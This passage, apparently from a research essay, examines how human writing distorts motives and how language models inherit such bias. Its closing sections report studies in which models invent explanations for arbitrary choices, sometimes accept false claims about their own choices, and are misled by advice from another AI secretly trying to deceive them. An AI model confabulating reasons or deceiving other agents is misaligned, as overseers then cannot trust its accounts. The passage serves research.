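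Paying people an extra five cents for each percentage they got nearly right made no difference in Ahler and Sood's study. The sum was small, but it was a fifth of the basic fee. This is probably because people can think of a kinder account of their opponents if they try, but can't produce a statistic they never knew.

Most people write about politics without any reward for accuracy, so a model that matches their writing may judge political opponents more harshly than those same people would if they had to bet on their answers. If so, a prompt that asks for the most accurate answer might help, as paying people for accuracy did, but it would do much less to correct false beliefs that everyone shares.

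### How well do models play partisans?

Simulated partisans are useful to political scientists only if they have the same biases as real ones. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested this with three gaps from surveys of Americans:

- The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's members rate its morality, intelligence and other traits and how its opponents rate them.
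- The subversion gap is the difference between how willing opponents think a party is to undermine democracy and how willing its own members say it is.
- The meta-perception gap is the difference between how a party's members actually rate the two parties and how the other side thinks they do.

Real partisans have all three gaps. They rate the other side as worse than their own, expect it to break more rules, and think its opinions of people are more extreme than they really are.

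Kang and colleagues compared several ways of creating a simulated partisan. The simplest gave a pretrained model a short list of facts such as age, income and party. Their own method gave it a long life story, which a pretrained model had written by answering interview questions while another model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. They also tried a more elaborate system in which GPT-4o analysed a life story as various experts, then worked out step by step what the person would say.

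Each cell of the table shows the gap in standard deviations (d), first for Democrats and then for Republicans.

| | Hostility | Subversion | Meta-perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.21 / 2.26 | 1.89 / 1.95 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, list of facts | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.49 / 0.45 | −0.82 / −0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, life story | 0.82 / 1.13 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.59 |
| Qwen2-72B, list of facts | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.34 / 1.21 | 1.68 / 2.80 |
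| Qwen2-72B, life story | 1.00 / 1.56 | 1.72 / 1.58 | 0.52 / 1.57 |
| GPT-4o, expert analysis | 3.63 / 3.76 | 3.60 / 4.56 | −0.26 / 0.68 |

The two pretrained models showed much less hostility than real partisans. These models had learned only to predict text, so the result counts against the simple theory that a model absorbs hostility from text and brings it to every role. It isn't strong evidence, because a pretrained model given a short list of facts may make little use of them, and answers that hardly depend on party produce a small gap. Life stories increased the hostility, but not to the human level.

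GPT-4o's simulated partisans had a higher d than people did, but they weren't more hostile on average. For Democrats, the average gap was 1.26 points, compared with 1.63 in people. The value of d was higher because the simulated people agreed with one another too much. d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation was about 1.63 / 2.21 = 0.74 in people and 1.26 / 3.63 = 0.35 in the simulation. GPT-4o rarely used the most extreme ratings, such as "a lot more immoral", but gave nearly every partisan the same moderate dislike of the other side.

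The negative figures for meta-perception are a clearer failure, because they imply that simulated partisans overestimate how well the other side thinks of people, while real partisans underestimate this.

Researchers have had trouble with simulated partisans for years. Wu and Dreher cite a 2024 study by James Bisbee and colleagues, which found that small changes to a prompt or a model update could change the simulated answers. They also cite a 2026 comparison of 15 models with seven large surveys, which found too little variety in the simulated answers. The problem persists in more recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which also tied people's survey answers too closely to their party.

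Models can play biased partisans, but the strength of the bias depends heavily on how researchers build the role. Making the simulated partisans too hostile is a separate error from making them too similar to one another. A campaign planner using simulated voters could get the average dislike about right and still miss both the people who might switch sides and those who hate their opponents.

### Is a model's picture of a party a stereotype?

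A model that plays a Republican may answer as Republicans do or as other people imagine they do. Kang and colleagues call the first deep simulation and the second shallow simulation. They cite Angelina Wang and colleagues, who found that models given only a demographic label tend to answer the way outsiders talk about the group.

A study from July 2026 provides a good measure of this. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Each person also guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. The researchers then told GPT-4o to answer as a typical supporter of each party, without giving it any positions to take. They calculated its score on each question as

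score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5),

where P(k) is the probability that GPT-4o would answer k. Because the role consisted of little more than a party label, these scores come close to showing GPT-4o's general picture of each party.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real average | 4.15 | 3.73 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o's typical supporter | 4.58 | 3.08 | 1.49 |

GPT-4o portrayed Democrats as more pro-environment than they are and Republicans as less so, making the gap between its two characters about three and a half times the real one. People in the Howard Beach study exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives by a factor of about four. The topics and scales differ too much for a close comparison, but both the model and the people overestimated the gap.

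Even so, the simulated Republican was closer to real Republicans than Democrats' beliefs were. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for green products by d = 1.49, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o. They thought the average Republican opposed such products, when he or she was moderately in favour. The simulated Democrat was less accurate than Republicans' beliefs about Democrats, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.24. Whether a model's stereotype helps or misleads someone may therefore depend on how accurate that person's beliefs already are.

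Each participant then talked for ten minutes with the simulated member of the other party. Democrats' guesses about Republicans became much more accurate (d = 0.71), as expected. Republicans' guesses about Democrats improved a little (d = 0.22), even though the simulated Democrat was further from the truth than their earlier guesses. They may have learned from the reasons it gave without copying its position. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party afterwards, but in a later experiment with Democrats, most of that effect disappeared within a week.

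A model asked to play a typical Republican might exaggerate to make the character recognisable, and give better figures if asked for the party's average. But there is some evidence that models stereotype groups even when asked for estimates. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on research in which models estimated the moral values of different countries. The models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. Because this research concerns countries, it shows only that a similar error about parties is plausible.

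Ahler and Sood's questions would be an easy way to test whether a model shares the public's misperceptions about who belongs to each party. Researchers could ask a model what percentage of Republicans earn over $250,000 and compare its answer with the real figure and the public's guess. A capable model may have memorised the published figures, so the questions should include groups that no famous study has covered. Researchers should also set a practical task, such as writing short biographies of 100 typical Republicans. If a model gives the right percentage but makes 30 of its 100 Republicans rich, the stereotype is still shaping what it writes.

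Motive-attribution asymmetry is harder to test in a neutral account, because the model has no side of its own. It could still think worse of one party than of the other, or think badly of both. Suppose that it learns about a party's motives from text by the party's supporters and opponents, and that a share w of this text comes from opponents. In the American figures from Waytz and colleagues, hate minus love is 3.63 − 4.47 = −0.84 for people's own party and 4.56 − 3.53 = 1.03 for the other. A model that averaged what it read would arrive at

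1.03w − 0.84(1 − w).

If supporters and opponents write equally often, this is about 0.1, so the model would rate love and hate as almost equally important. If opponents write three quarters of the text, it is about 0.56, and the model would attribute both parties' behavior more to hate than to love. This model would treat the parties equally and pass any test for political slant. But if people's own accounts of their motives are closer to the truth than their opponents' accounts, it would still be wrong about most people in both parties.

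### Does a model treat its own view as plain fact?

None of these studies tests naive realism in a model itself, and no published test of it seems to exist. A model could play a biased partisan perfectly and describe both parties accurately while still assuming that anyone who disagrees with it must be biased or badly informed.

Testing for this requires questions on which well-informed people can reasonably disagree. Confidence alone isn't enough evidence, because some beliefs are simply mistaken. If someone believes that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, for example, a model that explains the belief by bad information is probably right.

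Suppose a town closes a street to cars, and a shop on the street loses a tenth of its sales over the next three months. In the same period, a supermarket opens nearby. After reading the same news report, Ana concludes that the closure hurt the shop, and Ben concludes that it didn't. In separate conversations, the model being tested gives its own opinion and explains Ana's and Ben's. As part of the explanation, it rates how far bias explains each person's view, from 0 to 10.

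If the model agrees with Ana and gives Ben a higher bias score, that could be naive realism, or the report could really support Ana. To separate these, researchers need a second model that agrees with Ben. Let b₁ be the bias scores from the model that agrees with Ana, and b₂ those from the model that agrees with Ben. Then

N = ½ × {[b₁(Ben) − b₁(Ana)] + [b₂(Ana) − b₂(Ben)]}.

If the first model gives Ben 6 and Ana 3, while the second gives Ana 5 and Ben 4, then N = ½ × (3 + 1) = 2, and each model gives the higher bias score to the person who disagrees with it. If both models give Ben 6 and Ana 3, then N = ½ × (3 − 3) = 0, because both rate Ben as more biased regardless of their own opinions. Two models can differ in many ways, so one question wouldn't be enough. Averaging over many questions, with each model sometimes agreeing with Ana and sometimes with Ben, would remove most of the accidental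 differences.

The test also has to establish that the model has an opinion. A model whose answer changes whenever the question is reworded has no stable view to mistake for fact, so researchers should keep only the questions it answers consistently. This may exclude most party politics, where assistants often decline to take sides, but disputes about streets, recipes or management would work just as well.

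Further versions could vary what the people know. In one, Ben has also seen the shop's accounts from the past five years, which the model isn't given. A reasonable observer who learns this should become less sure of their own opinion and less inclined to attribute Ben's to bias. A naive realist would be slower to make either change.

Finally, the test should include a task that doesn't mention bias, because a model may have learned to sound even-handed whenever the subject comes up. The model could act as a newspaper editor who has two letters, from Ana and Ben, and must choose which to check because there is only time for one. People should do the same tasks. Robinson and colleagues' students thought that politics had influenced other people more than themselves, so an N above zero in a model wouldn't be unusual by human standards. But naive realism in a widely used assistant could affect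 far more people than it does in one person, because the assistant could repeat the same judgment to millions who disagree with it.

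## Does writing record why people act or how they justify it?

The reasons given in a language model's training text can differ from the real ones even if nobody lies. A colleague who misses a deadline may not know why they started late. If they do know, they may give their manager a more acceptable reason. They probably won't mention the office's usual workload, because everyone reading their email already knows about it.

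### Do people know why they acted?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but they gave reasons like the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, and many looked worried by the question.

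In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the related pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students could remember the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. These explanations may have been right for about half of the students who gave the expected answers, since 10% would have given them anyway, but nobody could tell from the explanations which students those were.

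Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause rather than by observing the actual one. In one test, students read an extract from a John Updike novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the extract's impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted much the same effect. If people often explain themselves this way, a model trained on their explanations mostly learns people's shared beliefs about what causes behaviour.

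That theory can leave out the situation entirely. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone when more bystanders are present. When they asked participants, in every way they could think of, whether the other people had influenced them, participants kept saying no. People who only heard a description of the experiments also expected bystanders to make no difference. Neither group would have written down the real cause, so a model trained on their accounts could learn to neglect situations even though they weren't blaming anyone's character.

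Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Other researchers think the shoppers were right. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), suggest that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. With identical stockings, this rule always leads to the right-most pair. If so, the shoppers were choosing by quality, as they said, and position affected only the order they looked in. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one isn't choosing it because it was Thursday. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics confuse a decision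 process with its psychological causes.

This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it doesn't help someone who has only their words. A reader who learns that a shopper chose a pair for its quality would expect her to choose the same one if the pairs were arranged in a different order, and would probably be wrong.

### Defending a choice that someone else made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

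Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of switches. The overall rate was at most 26% when counting every form of detection, including what participants said in an interview afterwards.

Some explanations could not have been true because they praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others described a feature of the face originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to classify because they would have fitted either face.

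Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. This result matters more for language models than the detection rate does, because a model usually has only the wording of an explanation. The experiment doesn't show that people's reasons for everyday choices are mostly false. Choosing between strangers' faces has no consequences, and people may remember their reasons better when they choose a job or leave a marriage.

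### Reasons that an audience will accept

People who know why they acted may still give another reason. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that each society and setting has a vocabulary of motives, a stock of reasons that people accept as explanations for what someone did. One of his examples is a medieval monk who writes that he gave food to a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God. Modern readers suspect a sexual motive, but Mills argued that their suspicion also comes from a vocabulary, in which sex is a familiar explanation. A model trained on the monk's words and the modern reader's comments would learn two conventions for explaining the gift, neither of which would establish why he gave it.

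In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) divide explanations of bad or unexpected behaviour into excuses and justifications. People who give an excuse admit that the act was wrong but deny full responsibility, while those who give a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was wrong. If a report is late, "the data came in late" is an excuse, and "the report was worth holding back until it was right" is a justification.

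False justifications and false excuses have different effects on the values an observer infers. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a false justification leads the observer to the wrong reward function, because it adds a love of careful work that the colleague may not have. A false excuse implies that the colleague wanted to be on time but failed because of circumstances or a mistake, so an observer who believes it could overestimate how much the colleague cares about deadlines.

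People sometimes give a reason that their listener has suggested. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes a game warden in Virginia who met a hunter with an untagged deer, a sign of poaching. The warden told him that the first thing he had to remember was to tag it. The hunter then said that he had tracked the deer for a long time, wanted to get it out of the heat and hadn't thought about the tag. He may have been telling the truth, but the warden had suggested forgetfulness before he gave any reason. Wardens told the researchers that they suggested excuses mainly to save time and stay safe around armed people. A transcript would look like a hunter's account of his own motives.

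Poulson and colleagues also cite research on traffic stops. Drivers tended to offer a justification when the police officer suggested they must be in a hurry to get somewhere important, and a denial when the officer only stated the offence. A record of the stop could therefore show the same driver as having urgent business or as not speeding, depending on what the officer said.

Researchers can measure how much people adjust their answers for an audience when they can check those answers against records or measurements. In election surveys, more people usually say they voted than official records show, and people tend to report eating less than their measured energy use implies. Poor memory or bad guesses about portions probably explain part of the error about food, but the errors about both voting and food make people look better. No official record exists of why people acted as they did,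 so someone who wants to look good has more freedom in describing their motives than in reporting whether they voted.

### What writers leave out

Even well-informed, honest writers leave things out. Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, 2013) explain it partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore don't mention what the listener already knows. They also prefer to write about things that interest them.

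Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times in roughly a trillion words of web text. The phrase "was late" appeared 368,922 times, compared with 23,997 for "was on time". Some uses of "was late" will be in sentences such as "it was late", but a program that extracted general claims about people produced the same imbalance. It extracted 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and only 14 of the claim that a person may be on time.

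Their crash figures give a sense of how large the distortion can be. The text contained about 1.75 million mentions of car crashes and 604,000 of plane crashes. The United States had 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, which works out to about 0.4 mentions per car crash and 7,300 per plane crash. The second rate is about 18,000 times the first, though the comparison is rough because the text also covers other years and countries.

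The same thing could happen with reasons. Suppose that workload causes 80% of late reports and carelessness causes 20%. Writers mention workload in a tenth of the cases it causes, because it is so ordinary, but mention carelessness in half of the cases it causes. Among the written explanations, the share that blame carelessness is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%.

Every explanation is true, but a reader who treated them as a representative sample would think carelessness was nearly three times as common as it is. The reader could correct the estimate if they knew the two reporting rates, but nobody knows these rates for motives.

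Reporting bias doesn't always favour explanations based on character, though. Writers also leave out ordinary desires, such as a colleague's wish to keep their job, and mention unusual circumstances, such as a flood in the server room. Unusual causes therefore get too much attention, whether they lie in the person or the situation. This leads to correspondence bias only where the ordinary causes writers omit are mostly situational, as they probably are in an office where everyone is overworked.

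Facts that never vary may be especially hard to learn from text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours given for objects in text with the colours people named when asked. The match was generally worse for objects with one typical colour than for those that come in several, presumably because few people bother to write that a banana is yellow. A pressure that affects everyone in a workplace equally may go unmentioned for the same reason.

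People who learn from language alone have this problem too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the inadequate information in what sighted people say. It also reports that models partly overcome reporting bias but still reflect biases in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested large models of the time, including Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias, whereas earlier studies had repeatedly found that smaller models made it worse.

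A capable model can learn things that people rarely state, and Gordon and Van Durme explain how text makes this possible. Someone who writes that Sally crashed her car but wasn't hurt implies that crashes often hurt people. Similarly, "he signed even though nobody was pressing him" implies that pressure is a common reason for signing. Models may learn a good deal about situations from such sentences. But what they learn about motives is harder to check than what they learn about colour, which can be compared with photographs and people's answers, because the people checking a model's answers about motives may share its mistakes.

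### When a stated reason is worth believing

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that verbal reports can be good evidence when people describe what they are attending to as they do a task, or very soon afterwards. Someone solving a puzzle can say which move they are considering, but if asked a week later why they are good at puzzles, they may give a theory. Many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson describe involve people identifying what had influenced them, which is closer to explaining why they are good at puzzles than to reporting a move.

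Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people's reports about themselves predicted their responses better than outside observers did. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim, that people explain their own behaviour no better than a stranger would. People seem to have some private knowledge of their reasons, even if they miss influences such as the order of the stockings.

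Most writing is still poor evidence by the standards of Newell and Shanks, who want reports to be immediate, to concern the information that guided the decision, and to be unaffected by a wish to look good. A memoir written thirty years later usually fails the test of immediacy, and a wish to look good often affects it too. A programmer's note, written while fixing a bug, meets the standards much better. The text that describes motives most fully may therefore be less reliable than rough notes that hardly mention them.

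Experiments also support the idea that a rationalization can be a fair guide to what someone will want next. Cushman describes a study in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. Those who believed they had chosen Greece came to like it more. In other experiments, people who had chosen one of two similar items were more likely to choose it again.

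Rationalizing can also teach people something true, as in Cushman's example of the infant at the ledge. Adults can learn from customs this way too. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who avoids it only because others do might conclude that she does so because it is dangerous. She would be wrong about her motive but mostly right about the seafood, and could then work out that she shouldn't feed it to a sick person.

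Whether the reasons people give for their behavior are a good guide for them depends on whether its hidden cause contains useful information. Cushman assumes that instincts, habits and customs usually contain such information, because evolution, experience or culture has shaped them. The position of stockings in a display contains none, so a shopper who picks the right-most pair because of its position and then decides that it is better made has learned something false. The reasons people give for following an old custom may therefore be better guides to what is good for them than their reasons for choosing from a shop display.

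Cushman also points out that people usually explain each other's behavior by beliefs and goals, even when habit or instinct is responsible, and that psychologists have hardly studied how people think about habit. If writers rarely mention habit, models learn from text that explains behavior mostly by goals, which might contribute to the overly rational predictions about gambles that Liu, Geng and colleagues found.

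### How different kinds of writing distort motives

Some writing exists to expose false reasons. A novelist can reveal that a character who talks about duty is really afraid, and people who gossip rarely accept the official explanation. Confessions, therapists' case notes and psychology papers also describe motives that someone had hidden or missed, so a model trained on all of this text can learn from far more than people's excuses.

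These sources have their own distortions, however. The novelist made up the fear as well as the talk of duty. A therapist's notes depend on the therapist's theory. Psychologists prefer to publish surprising failures of self-knowledge, so their papers may make people seem more deluded than they are. Confessions have an audience too, and the game wardens used friendly excuses partly to get people to confess.

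In a 1980 study of newspaper sports pages, Richard Lau and Dan Russell found that explanations of wins referred to the team's own qualities more than explanations of losses did. They also found more explanation of unexpected results than of expected ones, so reporting bias affects which outcomes get explained. In a 1990 study, Roy Baumeister and two colleagues had people write about one time they had angered someone and one time someone had angered them. People tended to give understandable reasons and mitigating circumstances for their own behaviour, but to describe the behaviour that had angered them as arbitrary or senseless.

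The table lists the most likely distortion in several kinds of writing. Apart from the entries on excuses and complaints, these are mostly inferences from how people write, not measurements.

| Kind of writing | Likely distortion |
|---|---|
| Excuses and apologies | Too much blame on circumstances, and intentions that are too good |
| Complaints and gossip | Too much bad character and deliberate harm |
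| Memoirs and official statements | Too much principle and planning, too little habit and luck |
| News reports | Too many unusual causes of every kind |
| Novels | Motives that are too clear and too important to events |
| Psychology papers | Too many hidden or surprising causes |

Mixing these sources won't necessarily cancel out their errors. Excuses and complaints distort in opposite directions, but people may write far more of one than the other. The mixture also differs by subject. Text about famous politicians contains many attacks by strangers, while text about grief is more often written by the person grieving. A model could therefore be too harsh about politicians' motives and too ready to accept what mourners say about their own.

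Online posts that ask who was at fault in a dispute would be a good place to measure some of this. Most give only the writer's side, so researchers would need disputes that both people had described. Suppose researchers collect disputes between flatmates about unpaid rent and count how often each person blames the missed payment on circumstances. If the flatmate who missed the payment does so in 70% of disputes and the other flatmate in 30%, the 40-point gap shows how much the explanation depends on who is writing.

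But the true figure could be below 30% or above 70%, because both flatmates might overlook the same cause. In the bystander experiments, both the participants and the people who only heard about the experiments overlooked the effect of the crowd. Researchers would have to look for the flatmates' missing cause outside the posts, for example in bank records showing that the tenant's wages arrived late.

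## Do language models take stated reasons at face value?

A careful reader can learn something even from excuses by considering who is speaking and what they stand to gain. Language models do this fairly well when the prompt states the speaker's interest, but much less well with real advertisements and persuasive advice. Models also give convenient reasons for their own answers, but this doesn't show that they would believe such reasons from people.

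### Speakers with something to gain

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on models mostly from 2024. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots a blurry picture contained. They then saw another player's number and could change their answer. The number was either advice, which a competitor might have falsified, or the other player's real answer, which the model had secretly observed.

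Like people, both models moved further towards a secretly observed answer than towards advice. But when the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases. People moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for observed answers.

In the second experiment, someone recommended a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. The speakers ranged from strangers to lovers, and they earned between nothing and $1,000 for the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with a theory of how a rational listener would respond. The theory assumes that a speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward R_L and their own reward R_S:

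R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S,

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a bad product would cost the listener 2 points and earn the speaker 10. For a close friend with λ = 0.9, recommending it is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, so the friend would keep quiet. For an acquaintance with λ = 0.5, it is worth 4. A recommendation from the friend is therefore better evidence that a product is good.

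Each model rated the speaker's trustworthiness, the attractiveness of the payment and the quality of the product. The table shows how closely each model's quality ratings correlated with what a rational listener would conclude from its other two ratings, and with people's judgments.

| Model | Correlation with rational listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
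| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The larger ordinary models did well, but the models trained to reason at length (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational listener was 0.79 when the model was the one receiving the recommendation, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is the position an assistant is usually in.

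The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, the correlations with the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The correlations were mostly higher for short transcripts than for long ones, so other details may have distracted the models.

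The drop probably looks worse than it is. In the second experiment, a model judged all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which made the differences between them obvious, but it judged each advertisement separately. Every YouTube channel also had a sponsor, so the channels' incentives probably varied less, which tends to lower a correlation. A correlation also doesn't show whether a model overrates products in general. The advertisement results do show that the models rarely used their own opinion of a speaker when judging what the speaker recommended.

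Newer models have a similar problem when they act on advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose the code that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, they succeeded about 71% of the time. Advice from another AI that was secretly trying to mislead them lowered that rate by 41 percentage points on average, while honest advice raised it to 91%.

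Yet the models could tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1 before acting, every model's average rating was negative for malicious advice and positive for honest advice. Performance returned to about its no-advice level when a program used these ratings to estimate the adviser's intentions and decide whether the model should listen. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, and the advice may not resemble human excuses because GPT-5 wrote it. But in both studies, models had relevant information about a speaker or a suggestion and often failed to use it until it was pointed out to them.

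### Motives that nobody mentions

People who give a false reason usually leave out the real one, so a reader has to think of it unprompted. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a follow-up to the study of the physician who reports a colleague's fraud, Wu and Shi (2026) tested whether models do this. They also used a story in which Stephan, an insurance company employee, learns that his colleagues have misled customers. In earlier research, 201 people had explained in their own words why he reported it or kept quiet. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers, depending on whether he reported it, mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass his colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a motive in at most 1% of its answers.

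When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma mentioned a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. A sentence about moving an armchair had little effect. So the model can recognise spite, but it seems to need a hint, which a person hiding a grudge would try not to give.

Ratings of the fictional physician suggest that stronger models are charitable too. Compared with people, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated the physician who reported the fraud as more concerned for others, by 0.59 to 1.59 points on a six-point scale, and less hostile, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

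A model might infer bad motives but have learned in post-training not to mention them. To check, Wu and Shi trained probes on short texts that state why someone acted, then applied the probes to Gemma's internal state just before it gave a rating. They scaled both the probe's output and the rating so that 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

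When the physician reported the fraud inside the clinic, the probe reading for hostility was 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02, a difference that could easily be chance. The reading and rating were 0.69 and 1.18 for duty, and 0.05 and 0.79 for concern for others. Gemma's ratings therefore don't seem to leave out much suspicion of hostility, but they are higher than the probe readings for both virtues.

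The probes may have missed motives that Gemma did infer, though. A sentence saying that the physician and the colleague were rivals for a job raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the self-interest probe's reading by only 0.03. The probe's low reading is therefore weak evidence that Gemma didn't infer this motive. The hostility probe responded much better to a hint of resentment.

Stephan and the physician also never give their reasons, so these results concern a model's first guess about a motive, not its response to a stated one. The results are still relevant to stated reasons, because someone who reports a colleague will usually say it was their duty, and a model that already expects a good motive has little reason to doubt them.

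### A test with reasons known to be false

Nobody seems to have tested whether models believe human reasons that researchers know to be false. The closest study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), repeated the photograph trick with AI-written text. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice, but in some trials the screen showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One person who had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate". Language models later sorted the explanations by which answer each one described. But the models saw both answers and only had to match the content, so this doesn't show whether they would have believed the explanations.

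The transcripts from the photograph experiments would make a good test. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) collected 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations that participants gave for choices they hadn't made, without noticing the error. In one of the latter, a participant says that the woman looks kind and resembles a good friend. Counting words and comparing meanings by computer revealed very few differences between the two sets of explanations.

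A model that read these explanations without knowing about the trick would be right to believe that people had chosen the faces they praised. The test should therefore explain the procedure: the experimenter swapped the photograph in half of the trials, and participants noticed about a quarter of the swaps, which the researchers removed. The model then reads one explanation and estimates the probability that the speaker originally chose the face they are praising. Since the wording reveals so little, the best estimate is usually close to

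228 / (228 + 163) ≈ 58%.

Researchers could score each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a real choice and 0 for a false one. A model that always answered 58% would have an average error of 0.24. If it found the explanations convincing and always answered 90%, its error would be

0.58 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.42 × 0.9² ≈ 0.35.

As in the bakery test, the model should also have to make a decision. Suppose it has to send each participant a print of the face they originally chose. It earns 10 points for the right print and none for the wrong one. It can check the experimenter's records first, which guarantees the right print but deducts 3 points. Checking earns 7 points and trusting the explanation earns 5.8 on average, so the model should check. In a version without any swaps, it should trust the explanation.

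The question has to be about the original choice, because in research that Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped face kept the new preference when they chose again later. Researchers could also use Wu's newer explanations, which a model is less likely to recognise. They should also give people the same tasks.

### Do models make up reasons for their own choices?

There is much more evidence about the reasons models give for their own behaviour. In one of the clearest demonstrations, from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. No secret choice existed, because the text and the model's internal state were the same in every run. When asked for their choice, the models gave answers that varied across the ten options, and they still supplied explanations that fitted whichever option had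 come up, so those explanations couldn't be why that option came up and not another. Models can also report an earlier reason when there is one, since they repeated the reason when the researchers had written both a choice and a reason into the text beforehand.

Models sometimes defend choices they never made. Wu asked 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to choose between two answers and give a reason, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some seem to have rejected the claim only because their reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given its choice without a reason.

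In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o changes its opinion to fit something it has done. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to rate him, ignoring the essay. In one condition they ordered it to take a particular side. In another they told it that it could choose freely, but that an essay on one side would be more useful to them. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations, where higher means more favourable to Putin.

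| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
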